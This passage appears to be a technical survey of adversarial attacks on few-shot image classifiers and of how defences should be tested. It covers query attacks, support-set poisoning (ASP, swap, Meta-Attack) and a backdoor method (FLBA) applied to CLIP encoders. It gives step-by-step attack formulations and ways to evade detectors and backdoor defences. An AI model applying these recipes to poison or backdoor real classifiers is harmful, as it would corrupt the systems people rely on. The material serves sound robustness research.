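# Fixed and adaptive attacks in testing the defences of few-shot image classifiers

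## Few-shot classifiers and the two kinds of test

A few-shot image classifier learns to recognise new classes of images from a handful of labelled examples of each. Most image classifiers need far more examples, which may not exist for a rare animal species or an uncommon disease.

An attacker can make a few-shot classifier, like other neural networks, misclassify an image by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The changed image is called an adversarial example, and researchers have proposed many defences against such images. Testers usually judge a defence by attacking the defended classifier and counting how many images it still classifies correctly. That count depends heavily on the attack. A tester can use a standard attack or study the defence and design an attack against it, and a defence that seems strong against the standard attack may fail against the designed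 one.

### Learning a task from a few images

The usual form of the problem comes from *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016). In an N-way K-shot task, the classifier receives K labelled images from each of N classes it has never trained on, and must then sort further images into those classes. The labelled images are the support set and the images to sort are the query set. A 5-way 5-shot task has 25 support images. Random guessing scores 1/N, which is 20% in a 5-way task. This baseline matters when reading results under attack, because a classifier that gave the same answer to every image would also score about 20%, and no attack on the query images could lower its score.

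The network learns to do such tasks by practising on many of them, which is called meta-learning. Vinyals and colleagues based it on the principle that "test and train conditions must match". In each practice task, or episode, the training program randomly chooses classes from a large labelled collection and draws a support set and a query set from them. It lets the network learn from the support set, then adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors on the query set. *Meta-Learning with Differentiable Convex Optimization* (Lee, Maji and colleagues, 2019) used 60 rounds of 1,000 episodes each. It kept the support and query images in each episode separate. It also used different classes for training, validation and testing, since the aim is to measure performance on categories that the network has not seen. Mini-ImageNet is a common benchmark of 60,000 small colour photographs in 100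 classes. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) used 64 of those classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing.

Methods differ mainly in adaptation, the step that turns a support set into a classifier for that task. Three families are common in work on robustness.

ProtoNet, the method of Snell and colleagues, averages. A network $h$ turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and each class $k$ gets a prototype, the mean of the features of its support images:

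$$c_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{class } k} h(x_i)$$

A query image goes to the class whose prototype lies nearest.

R2-D2 and MetaOptNet also keep the feature network fixed, but they fit a new last layer to each support set. R2-D2, from Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues (2018) in *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers*, uses ridge regression, which has the exact solution $W = X^\top(XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}Y$, where $X$ holds the support features, $Y$ holds the labels and $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps the weights small. MetaOptNet, from Lee and colleagues, instead fits a linear support vector machine, which finds a boundary with a wide margin between the classes.

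MAML (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017, *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*) fine-tunes all the network's weights $\theta$ by taking one or a few gradient steps on the support set's loss. A single step is $\theta' = \theta - \alpha\nabla_\theta L_S(\theta)$. Meta-learning supplies starting weights from which so few steps are enough.

Training all of these methods requires computing gradients through the adaptation step. An attacker with a copy of the model can compute gradients through the same step to work out how changing a support image would alter the resulting classifier.

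### Where an attacker can act, and how to keep score

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that without one no experiment could contradict the claim, or else any experiment could. In the work on few-shot classifiers the attacker usually wants any wrong label at all, and the limit on what the attacker can do is a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$. If $\delta$ is the change to an image, the budget requires

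$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \le \epsilon$$

so that no single pixel value moves by more than $\epsilon$. The usual budget for attacks on query images is 8/255, which is 8 steps on the 256-step scale of brightness. A mini-ImageNet photograph of 84 by 84 pixels in three colours has 21,168 such values, and the attacker may move all of them at once. Real attackers have no reason to respect this limit. Carlini and colleagues defend it all the same, on the ground that it makes robustness well defined and that a classifier which fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

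A few-shot classifier offers two places to attack, and Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, set them side by side. Write $f_S$ for the classifier that adaptation builds from the support set $S$, and $L(f_S; x^*, y^*)$ for its loss on a query image $x^*$ with true label $y^*$. A query attack comes after adaptation and changes one image that the classifier has to label:

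$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_S;\, x^* + \delta,\, y^*)$$

A support attack comes before adaptation. It changes support images, so that the classifier learns the task wrongly and then mislabels query images that nobody has touched:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{m} L(f_{S+\delta};\, x^*_m,\, y^*_m)$$

Here $\delta$ is a set of changes, one for each support image the attacker controls. The attacker normally cannot know which images the classifier will later have to label, so Oldewage and colleagues let the attacker optimise $\delta$ on a stand-in collection, the "seed" query set, and then measure the damage on other query images. Elsewhere in machine learning, an attack on the images to be classified is usually called evasion, and an attack on the training data is called poisoning. A support attack is a slightly unusual case of poisoning because it happens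 after a long meta-learning phase that was not attacked.

Researchers often choose between these two threats by assumption. In *Defensive Few-shot Adversarial Learning*, for instance, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) assume an attacker who can alter query images but has no access to the support set. Testing their defence against query attacks does not show whether it would withstand a support attack.

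The score in either case is robust accuracy. For an attack $a$ that produces the change $\delta^a_m$ for the $m$-th of $M$ query images,

$$R_a(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[f_S(x^*_m + \delta^a_m) = y^*_m\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. Under a support attack the term inside becomes $f_{S+\delta^a}(x^*_m) = y^*_m$. Testers average the result over many tasks.

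What a user of the classifier would like to know is a different quantity, the share of images that stay correct under every change within the budget:

$$R(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f_S(x^*_m + \delta) = y^*_m\big]$$

Any particular attack finds only some of the harmful changes, so $R_a(\epsilon) \ge R(\epsilon)$. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and the dispute over testing is about how far this limit is above the true value. Carlini and colleagues note that the worst case usually cannot be calculated exactly.

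*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein, 2019) reports attacks on the query images of undefended classifiers on 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet. The attacks used projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, which repeatedly changes an image in small steps that raise the loss and, after each step, cuts the total change back to a fixed budget. With 20 steps and a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to 0.00% for all three classifiers, from 70.23% for ProtoNet, 73.02% for R2-D2 and 78.12% for MetaOptNet. The tests used 150,000 images, which puts the standard error below 0.13 percentage points. That figure covers only the uncertainty from sampling test images. For a defended model, the possibility that a better attack exists is a far larger concern.

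### Replayed, stock and adaptive attacks

Attacks differ in how much the attacker takes the defence into account. A ProtoNet, for example, can be defended by a detector, a second small network that gives each query image a suspicion score $D$ and rejects the image if the score is above a threshold. An attack on this system succeeds only if the image gets past the detector and the ProtoNet then mislabels it.

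The least attentive attacker uses a replayed attack, feeding the guarded ProtoNet the same altered images they made last year on a different, unguarded classifier. Replaying images from one model on another is commonly called a transfer attack. An attacker can also replay altered images from one task on another task of the same model.

A stock attack takes somewhat more work than a replayed one, because the attacker runs a standard algorithm afresh on the ProtoNet being tested, such as PGD with its usual loss and number of steps. The new images are tailored to this ProtoNet, but the loss contains no term for the detector, so whether they evade it is a matter of luck. Replayed and stock attacks are both fixed attacks, because the attacker would have chosen the same procedure whatever the defence.

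An adaptive attack begins with the detector. The attacker asks what would make it fail, and writes a loss that rewards a wrong label and penalises suspicion at the same time, for example

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L(f_S;\, x^* + \delta,\, y^*) - \lambda\, D(x^* + \delta)$$

with $\lambda$ setting the balance between the two aims. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give a definition that fixes the order of events. An attack is adaptive if the attacker builds it after the defence is completely specified, exploits knowledge of that defence, and accepts no restriction except the threat model. If the designers respond by modifying the defence, the old attack no longer qualifies and the tester has to start again.

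*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) shows how much the results of the two tests can differ. Carlini and Wagner re-tested a detector by Gong and colleagues on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The classifier was an ordinary one with plenty of training data, and the detector was a separate network trained to tell original images from attacked ones. Carlini and Wagner first ran their own attack on the classifier alone, and the detector recognised the altered images with 98% accuracy. They then combined the classifier and detector into a single function with an extra "adversarial" class, which becomes the output whenever the detector flags an image. The same attack on this combined function, with a digit class as its target, succeeded every time.

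The attack needed only slightly larger changes to the images than it did against the classifier without protection. The average Euclidean distance between the original and altered images was 2.31, compared with 2.05 without protection. This attack looks for the smallest change that works, with no fixed limit on its size, so the detector would have kept some slight value under a strict limit. Even so, the 98% alone would have given readers the wrong idea of the defence.

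An attack that reuses images can still be adaptive. Carlini and Wagner also consider an attacker who knows how the designers trained the detector but has no access to the trained detector itself. The attacker trains a copy of the system, including the detector, generates images that attack the copy, and then uses those images against the original. This is an adaptive attack rather than a replayed one in the sense above, because the attacker took the defence into account throughout.

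### What "white-box" and "adaptive" leave open

An attacker is white-box if the attacker knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Papers differ on whether a white-box attacker also knows the defence, so "robust to white-box attacks" does not always mean "robust to attacks designed against the defence". Carlini and colleagues use white-box to mean full knowledge of the underlying system, including the defence. A review of detection methods, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), defines white-box by knowledge of the victim model and lists knowledge of the detector separately. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) includes a "defense-unaware" attacker who understands the classifier completely but does not know that a detector exists. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision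 Boundaries* (2022) calls an attacker who is equally unaware of the detector "black-box".

So the standard attack on the hypothetical ProtoNet is white-box for the classifier but uses no knowledge of the detector. A description of the attack therefore has to state separately what the attacker knows about each.

An attack is not adaptive merely because the attacker has complete knowledge of the defence, since the attack may use none of that knowledge. Something similar seems to happen in practice. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that authors often take an attack labelled "adaptive" because it broke an earlier defence and run it on a new defence without redesigning it, which makes it a stock attack against the new defence.

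The other confusion is over the word "adaptive". A few-shot learner adapts to a support set, whereas a tester makes an attack adaptive by tailoring it to a defence. A support attack has to work through the learner's adaptation step, because that is how a change to the support images reaches the classifier, but this does not make the attack adaptive. Suppose that the imagined detector screened support images and not query images. An attacker who ran PGD through ProtoNet's averaging step but left the detector out of the loss would be mounting a standard support attack, not an adaptive one. Whether an attack targets the support or the query images is independent of how closely the attacker has studied the defence.

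### Adversarial training, where the line blurs

The detector makes the distinction look sharp because it is a separate part that an attacker can either include or leave out. The most common defence has no such part. Adversarial training exposes the network to attacked images while it learns, so that it finds weights which give the right label anyway. In the few-shot version by Goldblum and colleagues, which they call adversarial querying, the aim is to find

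$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{S,(x^*,y^*)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(f_S;\, x^* + \delta,\, y^*) \Big]$$

where $f_S$ depends on the weights $\theta$ through adaptation. Each episode runs as before, with one addition. The network adapts to a clean support set, an attack then alters the query images to raise the loss, and the update to the weights reduces the loss on those altered images. Li and colleagues follow a similar plan but train on the clean and the altered query images together, with a further term that pulls the features and predictions for the two versions towards each other.

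Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. For R2-D2 on 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet, Goldblum and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell from 73.02% to 57.87%, while robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 0.00% to 31.52%. That robust accuracy is only about 11.5 points above the 20% that a classifier would score by always giving the same answer.

This procedure produces an ordinary few-shot classifier with different weights. It adds no detector or filter, so stock PGD already passes through the whole defence when it follows the gradient from the loss back to the pixels. Tramèr and colleagues advise testers to attack the full defence end to end wherever gradients allow it, and the stock attack does so here without any redesign.

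Besides Gong's detector, Carlini and Wagner tested a scheme by Grosse and colleagues, who had retrained the classifier itself to recognise adversarial images as an extra class. Carlini and Wagner had to construct a new function to attack Gong's detector, which was separate from the classifier, but they could use their usual attack on Grosse's single retrained network. Both attacks succeeded every time.

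Even when a stock attack is close to adaptive, the tester can strengthen it by taking more steps, restarting from more random points or changing the loss, and each change may find images that the stock settings miss. For the adversarially trained R2-D2, Goldblum and colleagues tried only more restarts, and the gain looks small. With 20 random restarts, robust accuracy on mini-ImageNet fell from 31.52% to 30.31%. Tramèr and colleagues warn that if the attack used in training often fails to find harmful changes, the finished model will not resist a stronger attack. A test that reused the same weak attack would miss this fault.

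Replayed attacks are also an unreliable test of adversarially trained models. On CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of smaller images, the adversarially trained R2-D2 scored 69.25% on clean images and 44.80% under PGD run directly on it. When Goldblum and colleagues replayed images made on another adversarially trained network, it scored 59.68%. Part of that gap may come from the replayed images having been made with 7 steps of PGD rather than 20, but a tester who used only the replayed images would have overstated the model's robustness by about fifteen points.

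Carlini and colleagues conclude that tests against non-adaptive attacks are "of very limited utility", because a defence must pass them but passing is never sufficient. Fixed attacks do have practical advantages. They take little effort and test every defence in the same way, whereas Tramèr and colleagues hold that nobody can automate an adaptive attack, so each new defence requires fresh expert work. Fixed attacks would still rank defences correctly if they overstated every defence's robustness by the same few points. But if they greatly overstate the robustness of a detector and hardly overstate that of an adversarially trained network, they can rank the detector first even when the network is more robust. Deciding whether fixed attacks are good enough for few-shot classifiers therefore requires evidence of how much they overstate robustness, and for which defences.

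## How attacks on few-shot classifiers are built

The main attacks on few-shot classifiers all build on PGD, which changes an image in small repeated steps. They differ in which images the attacker changes and which loss the steps increase. Some also require the attacker to compute gradients through the classifier's adaptation, which takes a lot of computation.

A toy task makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a ProtoNet turns each image into a single number, its position on a line, and the task has two classes with one support image each. The first class's support image lies at 0 and the second's at 4. Each support image serves as its class's prototype, so the boundary between the classes is halfway, at 2. A query image of the first class lies at 1, so the classifier labels it correctly. The attacker may move any image by up to 1.1 along the line. In a real network the budget limits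 changes to pixels, so 1.1 stands for how far a permitted change can move the features.

### Changing the query image

In a query attack, the classifier has already adapted and the attacker changes one image. PGD, in the form that Oldewage and colleagues use, starts by adding random noise within the budget. It then repeats this update for a fixed number of steps:

$$\tilde{x} \leftarrow \Pi\Big(\tilde{x} + \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\tilde{x}}\, L(f_S;\, \tilde{x},\, y^*)\big)\Big)$$

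The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attacker keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves every value by the same small amount $\gamma$ in the direction that increases the loss. The operation $\Pi$ then sets any value that has left the valid brightness range, or moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original, to the nearest permitted value.

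The sign step ignores the size of the gradient, which suits a budget that limits each value separately. If $g$ is the gradient, a step that moves each value by at most $\gamma$ can raise the loss by at most about $\gamma\sum_j |g_j|$, and the sign step reaches that maximum. Moving a value with little influence doesn't reduce how far the others can move, and many small contributions add up across the 21,168 values in a mini-ImageNet photograph.

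In the toy task, the loss grows as the query moves right, away from its own prototype and towards the other one. PGD moves the query from 1 to 2.1, past the boundary, so the classifier mislabels it. A query starting at 0.5 would reach only 1.6 and still be classified correctly.

The attacker needs the network's weights, the support set and the true label of the image. The support set determines the prototypes or the last layer, which stay the same throughout the attack. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. A 20-step attack therefore takes 20 of each per image, or 400 of each with 20 random restarts.

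That is practical in a test but computationally heavy in adversarial training, which needs new attacks in every episode. Goldblum and colleagues point out that attacks take up most of the computing in adversarial training, and that altering the support images as well would double the number of attacks. They tried it, found that it made models no more robust than altering the query images alone, and left the support images clean from then on.

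When PGD finishes, the attacker can store the altered image. But PGD computed the changes to fool a classifier adapted to one task. A task with other classes has different decision boundaries, so the image may not fool the classifier adapted to that task.

### Changing the support images together

Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, in *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning*, gave the best-known support attack its name, usually shortened to ASP. The attacker lets the model adapt to the support set as altered so far, runs the resulting classifier on the whole seed query set and adds up the loss. The attacker then follows the gradient of that loss back through the classifier, and through adaptation, to the pixels of the support images. All the support images that the attacker controls take a PGD step at the same time:

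$$\tilde{x}_i \leftarrow \Pi\Big(\tilde{x}_i + \gamma\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\tilde{x}_i} \textstyle\sum_m L(f_{\tilde{S}};\, x^*_m,\, y^*_m)\big)\Big)$$

How hard it is to get through adaptation depends on the learner. In a ProtoNet a support image affects the classifier only through its share of an average, so the extra factor is simply

$$\frac{\partial c_k}{\partial x_i} = \frac{1}{K}\,\frac{\partial h(x_i)}{\partial x_i}$$

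MAML is harder, because a support image acts on the classifier through the gradient that changes the weights. The attacker has to differentiate that gradient again. For a single fine-tuning step,

$$\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial x_i} = -\alpha\,\frac{\partial^2 L_S(\theta)}{\partial \theta\,\partial x_i}$$

and every further step adds another link to the chain.

An attack on the toy task can use the single first-class image at 1 as its seed query set. A ProtoNet compares squared distances, so the query's margin is its squared distance to the wrong prototype minus its squared distance to the right one, which is $(1-4)^2 - (1-0)^2 = 8$. The attacker wants to make this margin negative. Moving both prototypes left takes the first away from the query and brings the second closer, so the attacker moves each by the full 1.1. The prototypes end at −1.1 and 2.9, which reduces the margin to $3.61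 - 4.41 = -0.8$ and moves the boundary from 2 to 0.9.

The query at 1 is now misclassified, although the query itself is unchanged. The same is true of every other query from the first class between 0.9 and 2, including those the attacker never saw. A query attack would have had to alter each of these images separately. Misclassifying the query at 1 also required moving both prototypes. If the attacker had moved only one, the boundary would have stopped at 1.45 and the query would still have been classified correctly. Oldewage and colleagues describe the images as "colluding" because the changes depend on each other in this way.

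In this example the attack has a drawback for the attacker, because the classifier now correctly labels second-class queries between 0.9 and 2 that it used to get wrong. On a line, the attacker can damage one class only by favouring the other, whereas a real feature space has many more directions to choose from.

The attack weakens quickly when clean images outnumber altered ones. Suppose each class has five support images, the class averages are still 0 and 4, and the attacker can alter one image per class. Each prototype moves by $1.1/5 = 0.22$ and the boundary falls to 1.78, so the query at 1 is still classified correctly. In general, the boundary moves by $\epsilon m/K$ when the attacker controls $m$ of the $K$ images in each class. To reach the query at 1 by altering one image in five, the attacker would need a budget above 5.

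Real classifiers are more vulnerable than this arithmetic suggests. Oldewage and colleagues altered only 20% of the support images in each class, yet greatly reduced the accuracy of a model whose weights they knew. One reason must be that small pixel changes can move features a long way. Another may be the design of the model they attacked, Simple CNAPS. It classifies much as a ProtoNet does, but a second network uses the support set to rescale the feature network's internal signals for each task. An altered support image can therefore change the features of every other image, including the clean queries, as well as shift the prototype of its own class.

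ASP requires more of the attacker than a query attack does. Besides the weights and the adaptation procedure, the attacker needs write access to part of the support set and enough labelled images of the same classes to form a seed query set. The main experiments used 100 steps, each of which adapted the model afresh and computed gradients through the whole adaptation process. But the resulting support set can be stored, and it harms classification of all later queries in the task. Because the altered images may overfit the seed queries, Oldewage and colleagues report accuracy on the seed set separately from accuracy on up to 50 query sets that share no images with it.

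The earlier paper by Oldewage and colleagues also proposes a form of adversarial training that, according to its abstract, makes models considerably more robust to both support and query attacks. This does not contradict Goldblum and colleagues' finding. They argue for leaving support images clean based on accuracy when an attacker alters the query, which gives no reason to expect protection against a poisoned support set.

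### The swap attack

Oldewage and colleagues compare ASP with a simpler attack. After the model adapts to a clean support set, the attacker runs the ordinary query attack on a set of query images, then puts the altered images into the support set with their true labels. For example, if the network misclassifies an altered photograph of a dog as a cat, putting that photograph among the support images for "dog" makes the classifier associate dogs with the features of cats.

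This works badly on the toy task. Take a first-class image at 0 and a second-class image at 4. Each query attack pushes its image towards the other class, to 1.1 and 2.9. When these are used as support images, the prototypes are also at 1.1 and 2.9, and the boundary stays at 2. The two changes cancel because the attacker computed each one without regard to the other. If the attacker could replace only the second-class image, the boundary would fall to 1.45. With a budget of 2.5, the images would pass each other and end at 2.5 and 1.5. The boundary would stay at 2, but the classes would switch sides, so a classifier that used to label 90% of queries correctly would now get those 90% wrong. Poisoning can therefore push accuracy below chance, which an attack that only blurred the classes could not do.

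The example is too symmetrical to predict what happens in a real network, where images do not move straight towards each other, but it shows why one would expect ASP to be much stronger. ASP is stronger when Oldewage and colleagues test it on the model used to build the attack, but most of that advantage disappears when they test the same images on another model.

The swap attack needs the same knowledge as a query attack, plus write access to the support set. Oldewage and colleagues say it takes far less computation than ASP, because the gradient passes only through the adapted classifier. The saving must depend on the learner. With a plain ProtoNet, the attacker can compute the features of the seed queries once and reuse them, so an ASP step takes about as much computation as a query-attack step on the same number of images. The swap attack does save computation with MAML, where it removes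 the second derivatives, and with Simple CNAPS, where every change to the support set also changes the features of the queries.

### Attacking without any query images

An attacker may have only the support set. Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, designed an attack for this case. They call it MetaAttacker, but later papers usually call it Meta-Attack. Oldewage and colleagues believed ASP was the first poisoning attack on a trained few-shot classifier, but the earlier Meta-Attack does most of what ASP does and differs mainly in the loss.

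Meta-Attack replaces the missing queries with the clean versions of the support images. The attacker alters the support set so that the classifier trained on it mislabels the originals:

$$\max_{\tilde{S}} \; \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in S} L(f_{\tilde{S}};\, x_i,\, y_i)$$

Each altered image must stay within $\epsilon$ of its original, and the attacker may alter at most $k$ images. Meta-Attack again uses PGD steps, with gradients taken through adaptation, but it starts from the clean images without random noise. For MAML, Xu and colleagues say the attack needs second derivatives, because an attack that ignores them loses its effect as the number of fine-tuning steps grows.

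An attacker who can alter only $k$ images must choose which ones. A 5-way 5-shot task has 25 support images and 3,268,760 ways to choose ten of them, so the attacker chooses greedily. The attacker tries altering each image alone, keeps the one that raises the loss most, then tries each of the remaining 24 together with it, and continues until ten are chosen. This takes $25 + 24 + \dots + 16 = 205$ complete attacks. With the 100 steps per attack that Xu and colleagues used, that makes 20,500 gradient computations through adaptation for a single task.

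The attack was tested against MAML on 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives average accuracy on clean query images, in per cent.

| Support images altered | 1 fine-tuning step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.5 |
| 1 of 25 | 48.2 | 55.6 | 56.6 |
| 2 of 25 | 42.6 | 44.6 | 51.2 |
| 5 of 25 | 25.6 | 33.0 | 40.6 |
| 10 of 25 | 16.2 | 20.4 | 22.8 |
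| None, but fine-tuning from random weights | 23.4 | 23.4 | 27.5 |

Random noise of the same size on ten images lowered accuracy by only about one point, so the damage comes from the direction of the changes. With ten altered images, MAML did worse than a network without meta-learning. Xu and colleagues excluded tasks on which the clean classifier scored 55% or less, because they saw little sense in attacking a classifier that had already failed. The figures therefore describe only the tasks that MAML handles well.

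Xu and colleagues conclude that more fine-tuning steps make MAML more robust. But a weaker attack would explain the table equally well, since more steps mean a longer chain of derivatives, which may make it harder for PGD to find the harmful changes.

The toy task shows how a lack of queries weakens an attack. The clean support images lie at 0 and 4. Moving the first prototype left, as ASP did, would take it further from the image at 0 but also make the second-class image at 4 easier to classify. The summed loss is higher if both prototypes move inwards, to 1.1 and 2.9, but this leaves the boundary at 2, so the attack does no harm. ASP succeeded because its seed query showed that the first class extends to 1. With five support images per class, the images spread out around their prototype and are much better substitutes for queries.

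Xu and colleagues also aimed the attack at one class. When they altered all five support images of that class, the classifier recognised only about 10% of its query images. They then altered only images of a different class, for instance changing dogs so that the classifier no longer recognises cats. This worked on MAML, most clearly with one fine-tuning step, but had almost no effect on a ProtoNet. This is probably because MAML uses every support image to update all the weights, whereas in a ProtoNet a dog image affects only the dog prototype, so altering it can reduce recognition of cats only by causing them to be classified as dogs.

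### A support attack for tasks not yet drawn

The attacks described so far are made for one task with a known set of classes. *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker with a harder goal, which is to stop the classifier from recognising a chosen class $t$ whatever other classes appear beside it. Someone who plants poisoned images of a class in a public collection would need such an attack, because they cannot know which tasks others will build from it.

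The attacker starts with a fixed group of support images of class $t$, written $S^t$. Before each PGD step the attacker draws a new task around them, with other classes chosen at random, their support images $S^{-t}$, and new query images $Q^t$ of the target class. Only the images in $S^t$ change. In effect the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{S^{-t},\,Q^t}\Big[\sum_{x^* \in Q^t} L\big(f_{(S^t+\delta)\,\cup\,S^{-t}};\, x^*,\, t\big)\Big]$$

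where the average runs over all the tasks in which the class might appear.

Redrawing the other classes rules out changes that work against only one neighbour. In the toy task, moving the target prototype from 0 to −1.1 shifts its boundary with a class at 4 from 2 to 1.45, which harms the target class. If the neighbour is at −4 instead, the same change shifts the boundary from −2 to −2.55, which helps the target class. No shift along a line harms the target class in both cases. In a feature space with many dimensions, the attacker can look for a change that moves the prototype away from the real images of its class in a direction that does not depend on the neighbours.

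In an extended study, *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (2021), Tan, Chong and colleagues ran the attack on a ProtoNet and on two classifiers that learn how to compare a query with the support images, RelationNet and the Cross-Attention Network. The attacker altered all five support images of the target class with a budget of 12/255, or 6/255 or 3/255 in weaker versions. The step size was 0.05. If Tan and colleagues measured it on the same scale as the budget, a single step was slightly larger than the whole budget of 12/255 (about 0.047), which would be crude for PGD. They say they wanted workable attacks and did not look for the best settings. They also tried a second attack that, like Carlini and Wagner's, looks for the smallest change that works.

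The attacker needs the classifier's weights, the support images of the target class and labelled images of other classes to draw from. Each step takes more computation than an ASP step on a fixed task, because the attacker has to process new support images every time. Tan and colleagues attacked ten classes from mini-ImageNet and 25 from CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and generated 50 sets of changes for each class.

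The attacker can store the five altered images and reuse them unchanged in any task that contains the class, or store only the five patterns of change and add them to different photographs of the same class. The patterns work better in the first case, for which PGD optimised them.

### A backdoor in the support set

All the attacks so far make the classifier visibly worse, which the victim may notice. A backdoor avoids this by making the classifier give the attacker's chosen label only when an image contains a particular mark, called the trigger. The classifier behaves normally on other images.

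Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, first ran existing backdoor attacks on few-shot tasks and found that they mostly fail. These attacks usually add a trigger to a few training images and change their labels to the target class. This may go unnoticed in a large training set, but in a 5-way 5-shot task one mislabelled image per class makes up 20% of the data, and a person looking through the 25 images will notice the wrong labels. With so few images, the classifier also tends to learn either the trigger or the real classes, but not both.

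Their own attack, FLBA, has four steps. The attacker first designs the trigger, a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, so that it shifts the features of any image as far as possible. If $x^{p}$ is image $x$ with patch $p$ and $d$ is the cosine distance between feature vectors, the patch solves

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{x} d\big(h(x),\, h(x^{p})\big)$$

A large shift makes it easy for the classifier to tell images with the patch from images without it, even after seeing very few.

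In the second step the attacker hides the effect of the patch in images that do not contain it. Each support image of the target class receives an invisible change that brings its features close to those of the same image with the patch:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; d\big(h(x+\delta),\, h(x^{p^*})\big) + \lambda_1\, d\big(h(x+\delta),\, h(x)\big)$$

Each image of the other classes receives a change that does the opposite:

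$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; d\big(h(x+\delta),\, h(x^{p^*})\big) - \lambda_2\, d\big(h(x+\delta),\, h(x)\big)$$

The terms with $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ keep the features near the original ones so that the classifier still works on clean images. The attacker solves both problems with 80 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255.

Third, the attacker gives the victim the altered support set, in which every label is correct and no patch is visible. The victim's classifier learns from this set to associate the patch's features with the target class. Fourth, the attacker adds the patch to a query image.

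FLBA works on the features alone and never computes gradients through adaptation, so it needs less computation than ASP and the same construction can be used against different learners. On 5-way 5-shot mini-ImageNet, when the victim fitted a last layer to fixed features, 89.1% of the images with the patch were classified as the target class, and accuracy on clean images fell from 71.4% to 65.5%. With MAML, the attack succeeded on 81.2% of images with the patch, and clean accuracy fell from 65.2% to 63.6%. With ProtoNet, it succeeded on 60.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 69.9% to 61.6%. A classifier with no backdoor gives the target label about 19% of the time. A victim who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the larger drops, but few people with 25 labelled images would know that.

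Liu and colleagues then tested three existing defences on the classifier with a fitted last layer. First, they fine-tuned the poisoned classifier on clean images. The patch still worked more than 80% of the time after ten rounds on the clean originals of the support set, and 77.5% of the time after ten rounds on images from another dataset. Second, they varied the brightness, contrast, saturation or hue of the images. At most, this lowered the success rate from 92.7% to 91.6% (the starting rate was higher because these runs used a slightly different $\lambda_1$). Third, they used Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that sends all images to one class and computes an anomaly score. A score above 2 is taken as a sign of a backdoor. FLBA scored 0.67, while BadNet, an older attack with a visible patch and false labels, scored 4.64.

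Liu and colleagues did not tailor FLBA to any of these defences, so it was a fixed attack, but the defences still failed. The results show little about defences designed with FLBA in mind, such as a filter that looks for the patch in query images, where the attacker cannot hide it.

FLBA depends heavily on knowing the victim's feature network. When Liu and colleagues built the poisoned images on a different network, the success rate averaged about 20%, no better than without a backdoor. Building them on several networks raised it to just over 40%. If the attacker uses the right network, one patch works on any query image for as long as the victim keeps the classifier.

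### Classifiers built on vision-language models

It is a strong assumption that the attacker knows the victim's network if the victim trained it privately, but many people now build few-shot classifiers on CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, whose weights anyone can download. Liu and colleagues ran FLBA on four of CLIP's image encoders. The patch worked between 81.8% and 99.9% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was between 86.6% and 95.9%. The patch was more effective on three of the four encoders than on the smaller network trained on mini-ImageNet. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP's better features separate the classes so well that a patch can move an image clear of all of them.

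These tests used only the image side of CLIP. Many newer classifiers also use the names of the classes. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, describe one common form, in which class $c$ receives the score

$$s_c = h(x)^\top (w_c + \alpha_c t_c)$$

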